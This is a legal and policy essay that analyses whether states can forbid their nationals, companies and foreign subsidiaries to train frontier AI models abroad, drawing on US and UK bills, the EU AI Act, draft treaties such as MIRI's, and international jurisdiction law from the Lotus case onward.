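# Can national bans on unlicensed frontier AI training reach citizens, firms and subsidiaries abroad?

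## What would a ban on training abroad forbid, and whom must it reach?

Frontier training means training an AI model above a legal threshold, usually set by the amount of computation used. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that states agree to restrict it, either by licensing developers or by leaving the work to one international body. Only some states would join such an agreement at first. Each member state would carry it out through a national law, and national laws mostly govern what happens within a country's own territory. The question is whether a member state can also ban its citizens, its companies and their foreign subsidiaries from doing frontier training in non-member states, and whether the ban would have much effect.

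### What a frontier training run needs

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, step by step, until the model does well on its training data. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The supply chain for these chips is narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML is the only supplier of TSMC's machines, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

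Lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. That number can be roughly converted into chips and money, which a government could see. Suppose one H100, an Nvidia chip that is a common yardstick in policy papers, sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 8,000 chip-years, or 32,000 chips working for three months. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 32,000 would cost around $1 billion. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times smaller, needs only about 320 chips for the same three months, or $10 million of hardware. (Newer chips are faster, so the counts fall with each generation.) Renting is much cheaper than buying. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP at very roughly $100 million,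 and for one of 10^25 at about $10 million.

A developer also needs people and methods. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They also use an estimate that improvements in methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 10^24 FLOP four years later.

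A government can try to track large stocks of chips, because they are bulky, need a great deal of electricity and pass through few hands. Money, code and engineers cross borders easily. Controls on chips are therefore most useful while frontier training stays expensive, and rules that bind people and companies wherever they are matter more as it gets cheaper.

### FLOP thresholds as legal triggers

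A FLOP threshold is attractive mainly because a regulator can estimate a training run's computation, but not the model's abilities, before the model exists. Computation is a crude measure of danger, though, and LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares existing laws that use thresholds in roughly that way. The EU's AI Act attaches basic duties, such as technical documentation, to models at 10^23 FLOP. Heavier duties (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity) apply from 10^25 FLOP, and to smaller models that the European AI Office designates. California's S.B. 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and adds a revenue test of at least $500 million in annual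 gross revenue for the developer. A revenue test may suit disclosure duties, but it would be a weak point in a ban on training abroad, because a new company formed to carry out one run would have no revenue and would escape the ban unless the law also counted its parent's revenue.

The number of models above these thresholds is uncertain. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, gives three above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. MIRI's summary gives about thirty above 10^25 a year earlier. Both counts rely on outside estimates of training compute, because developers often don't disclose it. Estimates are adequate for a count, but a prosecutor in a criminal case would have to prove how much compute was used, perhaps from records in another country.

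### Licensing frontier training, or reserving it to one developer

A licensing system allows any developer that meets the conditions to train, while a reservation allows only one named body to train and makes it an offence for anyone else. The best-known proposal for a reservation is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, in one highly secure facility or perhaps a small network of them. Member states would share the benefits and impose a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else.

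Under the moratorium, signatories would order cloud providers to prevent any run above a set size "within their national jurisdictions". Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They also sketch a version with two thresholds. The state where a run takes place would audit and monitor it if it exceeded the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one would be unlawful by default. To sustain the moratorium, signatories would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan alongside a global cap on computation.

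Only one part of the proposal would bind individuals wherever they go. Scientists who join the consortium would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they leave. These clauses would not cover an engineer who never joined. Hausenloy and colleagues state that they do not address the legislation a moratorium would need, which is the part of the plan that matters most for training abroad.

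As of December 2026, no national law appears to reserve frontier training to a licensed developer, whether national or international. The evidence is best for the United States and the EU. The EU's duties, described above, do not include a requirement to get a licence before training. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three pending federal bills, only the MONITOR Act has a full licensing regime. It would require approval before a model's release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, so a developer could still train the model without approval.

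US practice is harder to classify than US statute. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not make it public. CBS News calls it voluntary (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), while Conner thinks it amounts to licensing in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, 2026). An industry accord followed in September, and at its launch the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). By early December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Even if Conner is right, this kind of arrangement does not make it an offence for an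 American to train a model abroad.

Britain has shown more interest in reaching abroad. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The clause would not require foreign firms to hold a licence to train. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law as "not something any one country could pass" and warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

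### The gap that a territorial ban leaves

Suppose a group of states adopts the consortium plan and each bans frontier training on its own territory. An AI company has its headquarters and most of its engineers in one of these states. It sets up a subsidiary in a non-member state. The subsidiary leases a data centre there and starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses no chips in any member state. The company's engineers supervise the run over the internet, and a few fly out to fix problems.

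The order to cloud providers might not help, since the data centre's owner may have no connection with a member state. Export controls would make new chips harder to get, but they don't affect chips already in the country, and some chips get past them. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

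Much depends on what "jurisdiction" means in the consortium plan. If it means territory, the company has done nothing unlawful. But a state can also have jurisdiction over its own nationals, and in that sense the plan might cover the company wherever it trains. Hausenloy and colleagues do not settle which meaning applies, and the 2025 MIRI draft uses similar wording.

The size of the gap depends on which states join. If the United States and China both belonged, few non-member states could offer the chips, electricity and political protection that a frontier run needs. With a smaller coalition, a company might have several suitable countries to choose from. There is also reason to think a ban on nationals would help. Frontier development is concentrated in a handful of firms, most of them American, so a few member states could have authority over a large share of the people and companies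 able to do it. But a non-member state with its own engineers and chips can train frontier models without those people and companies.

### The citizen, the company and the subsidiary

A ban that follows people abroad has three possible targets, and a statute that covers one of them does not automatically cover the others.

The citizen is the engineer or manager who works in the non-member state. Her citizenship links her to the member state, but the link may be weak if she emigrated years ago or holds a second nationality. She may work for the company in the example, or for a foreign laboratory with no other tie to her home state.

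The company that runs the project is also a national of the member state, usually because it was formed under that state's law. It can act abroad through a branch, which is legally the same company, but more often it acts through a foreign subsidiary, a separate company formed under the host state's law. Even if the parent owns every share and appoints every director, the subsidiary is ordinarily considered a national of the host state. A statute forbidding "our companies" to train abroad would therefore not cover the subsidiary unless it also included controlled companies or made the parent responsible for what they do.

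Which act a ban forbids matters as much as whom it targets, because in the example different people in different places contribute to the training.

| Act a ban could name | Who does it in the example | What a ban on this act alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The subsidiary, which runs the job on chips in the non-member state | Managers and investors at home who never touch the machines |
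| Directing | Executives at headquarters, who approve the run and set its size | Engineers who carry out instructions, and investors with no say |
| Funding | The parent company, which pays for chips and electricity | A project that the host state pays for |
| Supplying know-how | Engineers who send code and training methods, or advise the local staff | Work by staff who already have the skills |

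Three of these acts can take place entirely inside the member state. For example, an executive can approve the foreign run from her office there, and the finance department can pay for it from the same building. A member state could forbid both the approval and the payment without claiming to regulate conduct abroad, so a carefully drafted domestic law might close much of the gap. It could not reach an engineer who has moved abroad, or a subsidiary that has its own money and management.

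Banning a wider list of acts creates further problems. Sharing know-how is the hardest act to ban, because it overlaps with teaching, publishing and ordinary conversation between colleagues. Someone who shares a training method may not know whether the recipient will use it in a run of 10^23 FLOP or 10^26. A ban on supplying know-how would probably have to apply only to suppliers who knew of a run above the threshold or meant to help one. This requirement would protect lecturers and others who share methods innocently, but it would also make it harder to convict people who deliberately help with a banned run.

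### Making the law, trying the case and using force

Lawyers divide a state's authority into jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce. American taxation of citizens abroad illustrates all of them.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make a state's law apply to a person or an act. Congress uses it when it taxes the income of an American living in Lisbon. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case against someone and bind them to the result, as when a US court decides how much tax she owes. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to arrest, search, seize or otherwise compel, and a state can normally exercise it only on its own territory. US officials can take the money from her bank account in New York, but they need Portugal's consent to seize her flat in Lisbon.

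In the training example, a member state might pass a statute forbidding its citizens to take part in frontier training anywhere. Nationality is one of the accepted grounds in international law for jurisdiction to prescribe, the authority to make such a statute. If an engineer who broke the law comes home, a court there can try her. While she stays in the non-member state, her home state's police cannot arrest her, search the data centre for records of the run or switch off the chips unless the host consents. The company is more exposed because its headquarters, bank accounts and most of its staff remain within the member state's reach.

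## What do AI bills and draft treaties say about training abroad?

A US Senate bill, S. 321, already contains much of the wording that a ban on nationals would need, although it is meant to cut ties with China rather than carry out a treaty. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in January 2025 as the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would make it a federal offence for a "United States person" to do AI research or development in China, or anywhere for a Chinese organisation. Most later proposals focus on domestic training or access to the domestic market.

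### S. 321: Americans and the companies they control

Hawley's bill, S. 321, defines a US person very broadly. It starts from the definition in a 1992 statute on sanctions against Cuba, which covers citizens, permanent residents and organisations formed under US law. It adds "protected individuals", "wherever located or employed", an immigration-law category that includes refugees and people with asylum as well as citizens. It also adds any person or corporation controlled by anyone in these groups.

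The bill borrows its definition of control from US foreign investment rules, which define it as the power to decide important matters in a company. This power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats or a contract, and it counts even if nobody uses it. The subsidiary in the training example would therefore be a US person in its own right, and a prosecutor would not have to show that the parent ordered the run. Any company the subsidiary controlled would also be a US person.

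The bill applies the words "wherever located or employed" to protected individuals but not to companies. It also joins protected individuals to permanent residents with an "and", so read literally, it requires a person to be both. The omission of companies probably matters little for work inside China, because the offence names China as a place where Americans may not do the work. It could matter for an American subsidiary that works for a Chinese company in Singapore. US courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly shows otherwise, and a defence lawyer would look for gaps in the wording. A law against training abroad would do better to attach "wherever located" to the offence, so that it applied to everyone the statute covers.

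The bill covers all four acts that a ban on training abroad might name. A US person may not intentionally conduct the research or development, or attempt, aid or conspire in it. This would cover most executives who direct a project from the United States. US persons also may not transfer information about AI research to or from China or a Chinese organisation. A separate section forbids knowingly investing in or lending to a Chinese AI company, but only if the company helps China's programme for military use of civilian technology, helps to develop surveillance, or is implicated in human rights abuses.

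S. 321 has no compute threshold. Its definition of AI includes any automated system, software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", among other functions. An American in Shanghai who improved a program for scheduling buses might commit the offence. A professor in Ohio who wrote a machine-learning paper with a colleague at a Beijing university might too, because the Chinese organisations the bill covers include every university and company formed under Chinese law, even the Chinese subsidiaries of American firms. The bill treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

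This is far more than a treaty on frontier training would require. A legislature could keep the definition of US person and replace the banned act with unlicensed training above a FLOP threshold, anywhere in the world. The law would then not need a list of countries to be updated each time a state joined or left the agreement.

The penalties would need more changes. A company that broke the research ban would pay up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose any federal licence, contract, grant or public benefit, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for triple its damages and ask a court to order the work to stop. Such an order might be more useful than a fine if officials learned of a training run early, since a run can take months.

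The research offence carries no prison term, but the bill's bans on exports and financing use the penalties in the export-control and sanctions statutes, which allow up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An American could therefore go to prison for lending money to a Chinese AI company but only be fined for building its models, though prosecutors might get round this by also charging the engineer under the export ban. The $100 million cap on the fine is also low. Clark roughly estimates that renting the chips for a single 10^26 FLOP run cost about that much in 2024, so a rich company could treat the fine as a doubling of its compute bill. Losing federal contracts and licences would probably worry a large developer more.

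For engineers who are not citizens, the immigration consequences may be the harshest part of S. 321, which would make the research offence an "aggravated felony" in immigration law. A permanent resident convicted of an aggravated felony faces deportation, has few ways to fight it and usually cannot become a citizen later. The threat could work well as a deterrent. But deporting a skilled engineer also ends the permanent residence that made her a US person, so the ban might no longer apply to her abroad.

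The Senate referred S. 321 to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is closer in substance to what a treaty would require, because it bans kinds of AI rather than ties with one country. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and issued its rules. After that,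 companies would need a charter from the department, much like a licence, to build or sell advanced AI.

Under the bill, no person could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to a critical article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026). One of these traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Schlangen argues that the leading companies' current models already qualify, and cites the sponsors' statement that today's models can automate research. If Schlangen is right, the bill would ban most frontier training, regardless of how many FLOP it used.

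US courts presume that statutes apply only at home, so they do not usually read general words like "no person" as covering people abroad, even Americans. They would look for clearer language elsewhere in the bill, and neither the sponsors' summary nor these press accounts point to any. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, treats development abroad as a matter for foreign policy. The United States would pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. Roll Call adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. These measures concern what other governments allow, so an American company could go on training in a country that had not yet agreed.

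The ban on funding would close part of that gap even if courts confined the bill to US territory. It would cover payments from the parent company's headquarters and a California venture fund's investment in the project. The ban on possession would also bar the company from bringing the finished model back to its American servers.

A rule against evasion is also useful. Sanders and Casar propose penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. Suppose a company halts a project in San Francisco when the pause begins, then has its lawyers form a subsidiary overseas to finish it. Most of that plan takes place in the United States, so a prosecutor could call it circumvention without showing that the pause applies overseas. That argument would be harder to make against a foreign subsidiary that had been training models for years before the law passed.

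Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving a company and revoking its charter. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A US court can dissolve an American parent, but not a subsidiary formed under another country's law. The parent's shares in the subsidiary would pass to creditors or a buyer, so the foreign laboratory might survive under new owners. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison suggests an easy amendment, which is to copy the federal atomic weapons statute's express coverage of US nationals who act outside the country.

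The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Roll Call also reports that some critics, including people in the tech industry according to Casar, object to any mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. A clause covering Americans abroad would partly address this objection, since American firms could not escape the pause by moving, but it would do nothing about Chinese competitors, who are probably the greater concern for most of these critics. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI should be a priority for the next Congress, and its drafters will have to decide whether it applies to Americans overseas.

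The MONITOR Act would probably not require approval for a model that a company trained abroad and never released in the United States.

### A British bill that stops at the border

The British counterpart to S. 5493 expressly excludes conduct abroad. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Even so, its drafting shows how much a purely territorial law can reach.

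ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The offences also cover reckless conduct. Under Section 38, however, nobody would commit any of the bill's offences "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A British engineer who moved to a non-member state and joined a laboratory there would therefore commit no offence under the bill, nor would a British company that kept its whole training project abroad.

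A company may find it difficult to keep a whole project outside the UK. Under section 38, an activity takes place in the UK if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place there. A London company that leased chips in the Gulf but planned, staffed and supervised the run from its own offices might meet that test. This is uncertain because the draft gives no measure of "substantial", and a court might give most weight to the computation, which happened in the Gulf. A prosecutor could avoid the issue by charging the work done in London as facilitation. An engineer who wrote training code in Cambridge for the foreign run would have committed the whole facilitation offence in the UK.

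The draft is clearer about people abroad who direct training in the UK. Someone in Dubai who directs or causes training in Manchester counts as acting in the UK, and a court may consider who approved the project, funded it and allocated the chips. A ban on training abroad would need the reverse rule, so that a person in London who directs training in Dubai counts as acting in London. The same evidence of approvals, budgets and staffing would show who directed the training.

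Under the draft's rule on accomplices, an individual who helps someone else commit an offence is also guilty of it. But a foreign subsidiary that trains wholly outside the UK commits no offence, so people in London who help it could not be guilty as accomplices. They would be guilty only if their own acts amounted to facilitation. Any law that exempts training abroad but is meant to punish support from home should therefore make that support an offence in its own right.

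ControlAI proposes much heavier penalties than Hawley. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order forfeiture of model weights, code and hardware connected with the offence, though British officers could seize hardware abroad only with the host country's help.

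The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence. It lists verification, the accession of new states and measures to induce outsiders to join as things the agreement should include, but it does not list rules on the parties' own nationals abroad.

### Reaching foreign developers through the market

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of their nationality or where they are established. A company that trains in Texas and sells in Germany must meet the same duties as a company in Paris. Article 54 requires most non-EU providers of these models to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can deal with. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

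Training alone does not trigger these duties. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a French company trained a model of 10^26 FLOP outside the EU and did not offer it to European customers, little of the Act would apply to the run. If the company did offer the model in Europe, the Act would cover it, as it would a company of any other nationality.

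A market rule has two weaknesses as a way to enforce a ban on training. It takes effect only once the model exists, when the company may already have used it for further research or lost it to thieves. It also gives regulators no leverage over a developer that can do without the market, such as a state laboratory. Its great advantage is that it covers developers with no American or European owners, staff or headquarters, whom a ban on nationals would miss. If member states together had most of the world's paying customers and refused to admit any model trained without a licence, few commercial developers would have a reason to move, although one that hoped to reach superintelligence first might not care about sales in the meantime.

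Another option is to regulate by where harm might occur. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends that a British law cover any company, wherever it is, if its systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain. Such a clause would not depend on a sale, so it could apply to a laboratory that kept its models to itself. It would also cover foreigners working entirely in their own country, and their government might well object. The paper warns against asserting too much power abroad and suggests that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping a power to act directly in emergencies.

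### MIRI's draft treaty

National laws of this kind would vary less if a treaty specified what its parties must enact. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is one of the most detailed proposals for such a treaty, and its limits are stricter than those in S. 5493. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training runs as large as those used for some existing models. The draft would also prohibit clusters of more than sixteen H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities and restrict research into better training methods.

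Article I requires each party to refrain from developing superintelligence and to prohibit and prevent its development within its "borders and jurisdictions". Each party must not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. It must also "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties against development in non-party states.

These duties do not expressly require a party to bind its nationals abroad. The word "jurisdictions" could imply this requirement, since the drafters added it to "borders" and presumably meant more than territory. A state that could forbid its companies to train abroad but does not might also be said to "permit" it. These arguments are reasonable, but a reluctant government could easily reject them. "Jurisdictions" might refer only to ships, aircraft, military bases and other places under a state's control. The Chemical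 Weapons Convention supports this narrower reading, because it has a separate clause for nationals, which would have been unnecessary if its negotiators had thought "jurisdiction" covered them.

The duty to "assist, or not impede" is weaker still, because a party could comply by not interfering. Suppose a company from one party trains a model in a non-party state and another party freezes the company's assets. The home government would have to let the freeze proceed if it was reasonable. It would probably breach Article I if it ordered the company to ignore the freeze. But it would not have to investigate the company or prosecute anyone.

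The omission may reflect how many states Scher and colleagues expect to join. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country and suppress AI development in the rest, with economic sanctions if necessary. Companies would then have few places to go. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. American and Chinese engineers who moved to that developer could help it catch up sooner. A rule on nationals would matter most in the treaty's early years, when membership was incomplete and the parties' citizens made up most of the world's experts.

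A short clause could fill the gap by requiring each party to make it a crime for its nationals to take part in prohibited training anywhere in the world. Binding nationals would no longer be optional, so a government could not attract AI companies by promising to ignore what they did overseas. Countries would also find it easier to cooperate over suspects. Most extradition treaties require double criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both states. If every party had the same offence, an American who trained a model in a non-party state and later flew to Japan could not contest extradition by arguing that her conduct was lawful in Japan.

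Companies could still argue about who counts as a "national" under the clause. A parent company could claim that the treaty did not cover its foreign subsidiary. To cover the subsidiary, the negotiators would have to include controlled companies explicitly, as Hawley did in S. 321. Some governments would be reluctant to agree because other countries could then regulate companies formed under those governments' laws.

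## Does international law let a state forbid its nationals to train models abroad?

International law allows a state to forbid its citizens and companies formed under its law to train AI models abroad. Governments have long accepted that a state can apply its criminal law to its nationals in other countries, and it does not need the host country's consent to do so. The law is less settled for permanent residents. A ban on foreigners who train models in their own countries would be much harder to defend.

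No general treaty sets out when a state may make laws about conduct abroad. The rules are customary, meaning they come from what states do in the belief that international law permits or requires it. Lawyers usually start with the Lotus case of 1927, which arose from a collision at sea.

### The *Lotus* case and the accepted bases

In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and acts abroad, although they may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the steamer reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France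 argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law authorising the prosecution. The Permanent Court agreed with Turkey that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

States rarely rely on so broad a freedom now. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* finds that their practice is closer to *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*, a draft convention that Harvard Research, a group of American scholars, published in 1935. On that approach, a state needs one of several recognised links to the conduct. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an unofficial but influential summary by the American Law Institute, takes a similar view. Dodge (2018), who helped write the Restatement, explains in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* that the basic requirement is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. The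 Restatement lists six common connections.

| Basis | Link to the state | Whom it might cover when a model is trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | At least part of the conduct happens there | An executive who approves the foreign run from headquarters |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect there | A foreign developer whose model causes serious damage there |
| Nationality | The person or company responsible is its national | A citizen who trains a model anywhere |
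| Nationality of the victim | The conduct harms one of its nationals | Nobody, until a model has hurt someone |
| Protection of the state | The conduct threatens its security or another fundamental interest | A foreign developer whose project it regards as a security threat |
| Universality | None, because the offence concerns all states, as piracy and torture do | Nobody at present, since frontier training is not such an offence |

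The dispute between France and Turkey in the *Lotus* case doesn't affect a ban on nationals because, as the court noted, even the stricter view makes an exception for a state's own nationals. The dispute does matter for foreigners. On Turkey's view, a member state could ban a foreigner's training run abroad unless someone could identify a rule against such a ban, while on the Harvard approach the state would first have to show a link.

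### Why nationality is the strongest basis

The Harvard scholars surveyed the criminal codes of their time and found that practically every state punished at least some crimes its nationals committed abroad. Civil law countries such as France and Italy covered a wide range of offences. Britain and the United States covered only particular ones, though their courts and writers agreed that they could cover more. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), which concerned an American in France who ignored an order to come home and testify, the US Supreme Court said the case raised no question of international law. Ryngaert still describes the principle as "largely uncontested".

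The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, a British statute on the Harvard Research list, closely parallels a ban on unlicensed training. It makes it an offence for British subjects anywhere in the world to enlist without a licence in the forces of a foreign state that is at war with a country at peace with Britain. The foreign state wants these recruits, so international law has long tolerated laws that forbid citizens to do something without permission even when a foreign government wants them to do it.

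Many states' own laws let them prosecute a national for conduct abroad only if it was also a crime where it happened, a form of double criminality. This condition would defeat a ban on training abroad, since the attraction of a non-member state is that training is lawful there. But Ryngaert finds no indication that international law requires the condition. A member state whose criminal code contains it could make an exception for frontier training.

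The usual justification for nationality jurisdiction is allegiance, meaning that a citizen owes her state obedience because she can call on it for protection abroad. Some scholars find this unconvincing, since a Norwegian's theft in Peru does little to disturb public order in Norway. Their objection is weaker for frontier training, because a developer can copy a finished model across a border in hours, and supporters of a ban believe that a sufficiently capable model would endanger every country. If they are right, Norway has a stronger reason to stop a Norwegian from training such a model in Peru than to punish her for stealing there.

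Under the Harvard rule, a state may prosecute its national for taking part in an offence abroad, such as unlicensed training by a foreign project, even if everyone else involved is foreign. Her nationality does not give the state jurisdiction to prosecute her foreign colleagues.

### What the other bases could add for foreigners

Territorial jurisdiction is the best basis for reaching those colleagues. Under Article 3 of the Harvard draft, a state that has jurisdiction over an offence committed partly on its soil also has jurisdiction over people who take part from abroad. If a member state makes it a crime to direct an unlicensed run, and an executive directs one from her office there, a foreign manager who helps her from the host state could be liable as a participant. But the link to the territory must be more than trivial. Ryngaert doubts that a single email passing through a local server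 should be enough, partly because the sender could not foresee which country's law would apply.

The effects principle is poorly suited to a ban on training. States developed it mainly for competition law, to deal with foreign companies whose price-fixing makes domestic customers pay more. A training run may have no effect outside the data centre until someone uses, steals or loses control of the model. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 predecessor of the current Restatement, also covered conduct "intended to have" a substantial effect. That would help against a developer building a weapon to use on a member state, but most developers intend no harm.

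The *Lotus* judgment does not fill the gap. The court relied on deaths aboard the Turkish ship, and death is part of the definition of manslaughter, whereas unlicensed training would be an offence even if nobody was hurt. A state could instead make it an offence to cause serious damage with an unlicensed model, and the effects principle would support applying that law to a foreigner. But the state could apply it only after the damage that a training ban is supposed to prevent.

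The protective principle covers foreigners whose conduct threatens a state's security, even if it causes no harm within the state's territory. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting. Ryngaert finds that international law largely leaves states to define their own security. A member state could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its existence, which is a far graver danger than counterfeiting.

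Other states could also invoke the protective principle. China's 2020 security law for Hong Kong already covers offences committed from outside the territory by people who are not permanent residents. If a government may criminalise any foreign research it considers dangerous, China could prosecute engineers for what they build in California. To limit such overreach, the Harvard draft excluded acts that the foreigner had a guaranteed liberty to commit under local law. A licence from the host government might amount to such a liberty, though the mere absence of a ban might not. The protective principle is therefore a plausible basis for prosecuting a foreigner who trains a model to attack a member state, but a weak one for banning all large training runs by foreigners.

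### A treaty binds its members, not the host

A treaty would not give its member states authority over a host state that did not join. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) states the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The host would not have to ban training, admit inspectors or hand over engineers.

A member's authority over its citizens in the host state comes from customary law and would exist without the treaty, so the rule does not protect them. The treaty can add a duty, owed to the other members, to use that authority. Ryngaert notes that the UN Torture Convention obliges parties to establish jurisdiction over their nationals, while the UN Convention against Corruption usually leaves the choice to them. A treaty on frontier training could close the gap in MIRI's draft by following the Torture Convention.

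Binding one's own nationals also differs from regulating the host state. Suppose Canada joins the agreement, the host does not, and a Canadian engineer leaves a laboratory there because Canadian law forbids her work. The host's law has not changed. Its government can keep the laboratory licensed, let it replace her with a local engineer, and refuse to extradite any Canadian who stays. Canada has regulated only its own national, and any effect on the laboratory comes from her compliance.

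The same limit applies to the host's citizens. Several treaties oblige their parties to extradite or prosecute any suspect found on their territory, and members might want a similar clause for unlicensed training. But according to Ryngaert, a state can't use such a clause against nationals of countries that haven't ratified the treaty, although national laws don't always follow this rule. A host-state engineer who flew to a member country for a conference would have a good argument that the treaty didn't apply to her.

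### Dual nationals, residents and stateless researchers

An engineer who is a citizen of both a member state and the host can expect each to treat her as its national. Under the Harvard Research rule, a second nationality does not reduce the first state's jurisdiction. If the host ordered her to work in a national laboratory, she would break the member state's law by going and the host's by refusing. Article 14 of the Harvard draft forbids punishing foreigners for acts that local law required of them, but the member state's courts would not treat her as a foreigner. The Harvard Research does suggest that the host might have grounds for an international claim if the member state denied her such a safeguard.

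Giving up citizenship protects an engineer only if she does it before joining the project, because a person who was a national at the time of the offence remains liable after renouncing. The draft also allows a state to prosecute someone who became its citizen after the offence. Its drafters admitted that this was difficult to justify in theory, and a modern court might well refuse to convict someone under a law that did not apply to her when she acted. The power would also be unwise, because member states should want engineers to leave foreign projects and settle in their territory, and the threat of prosecution on naturalisation would discourage them.

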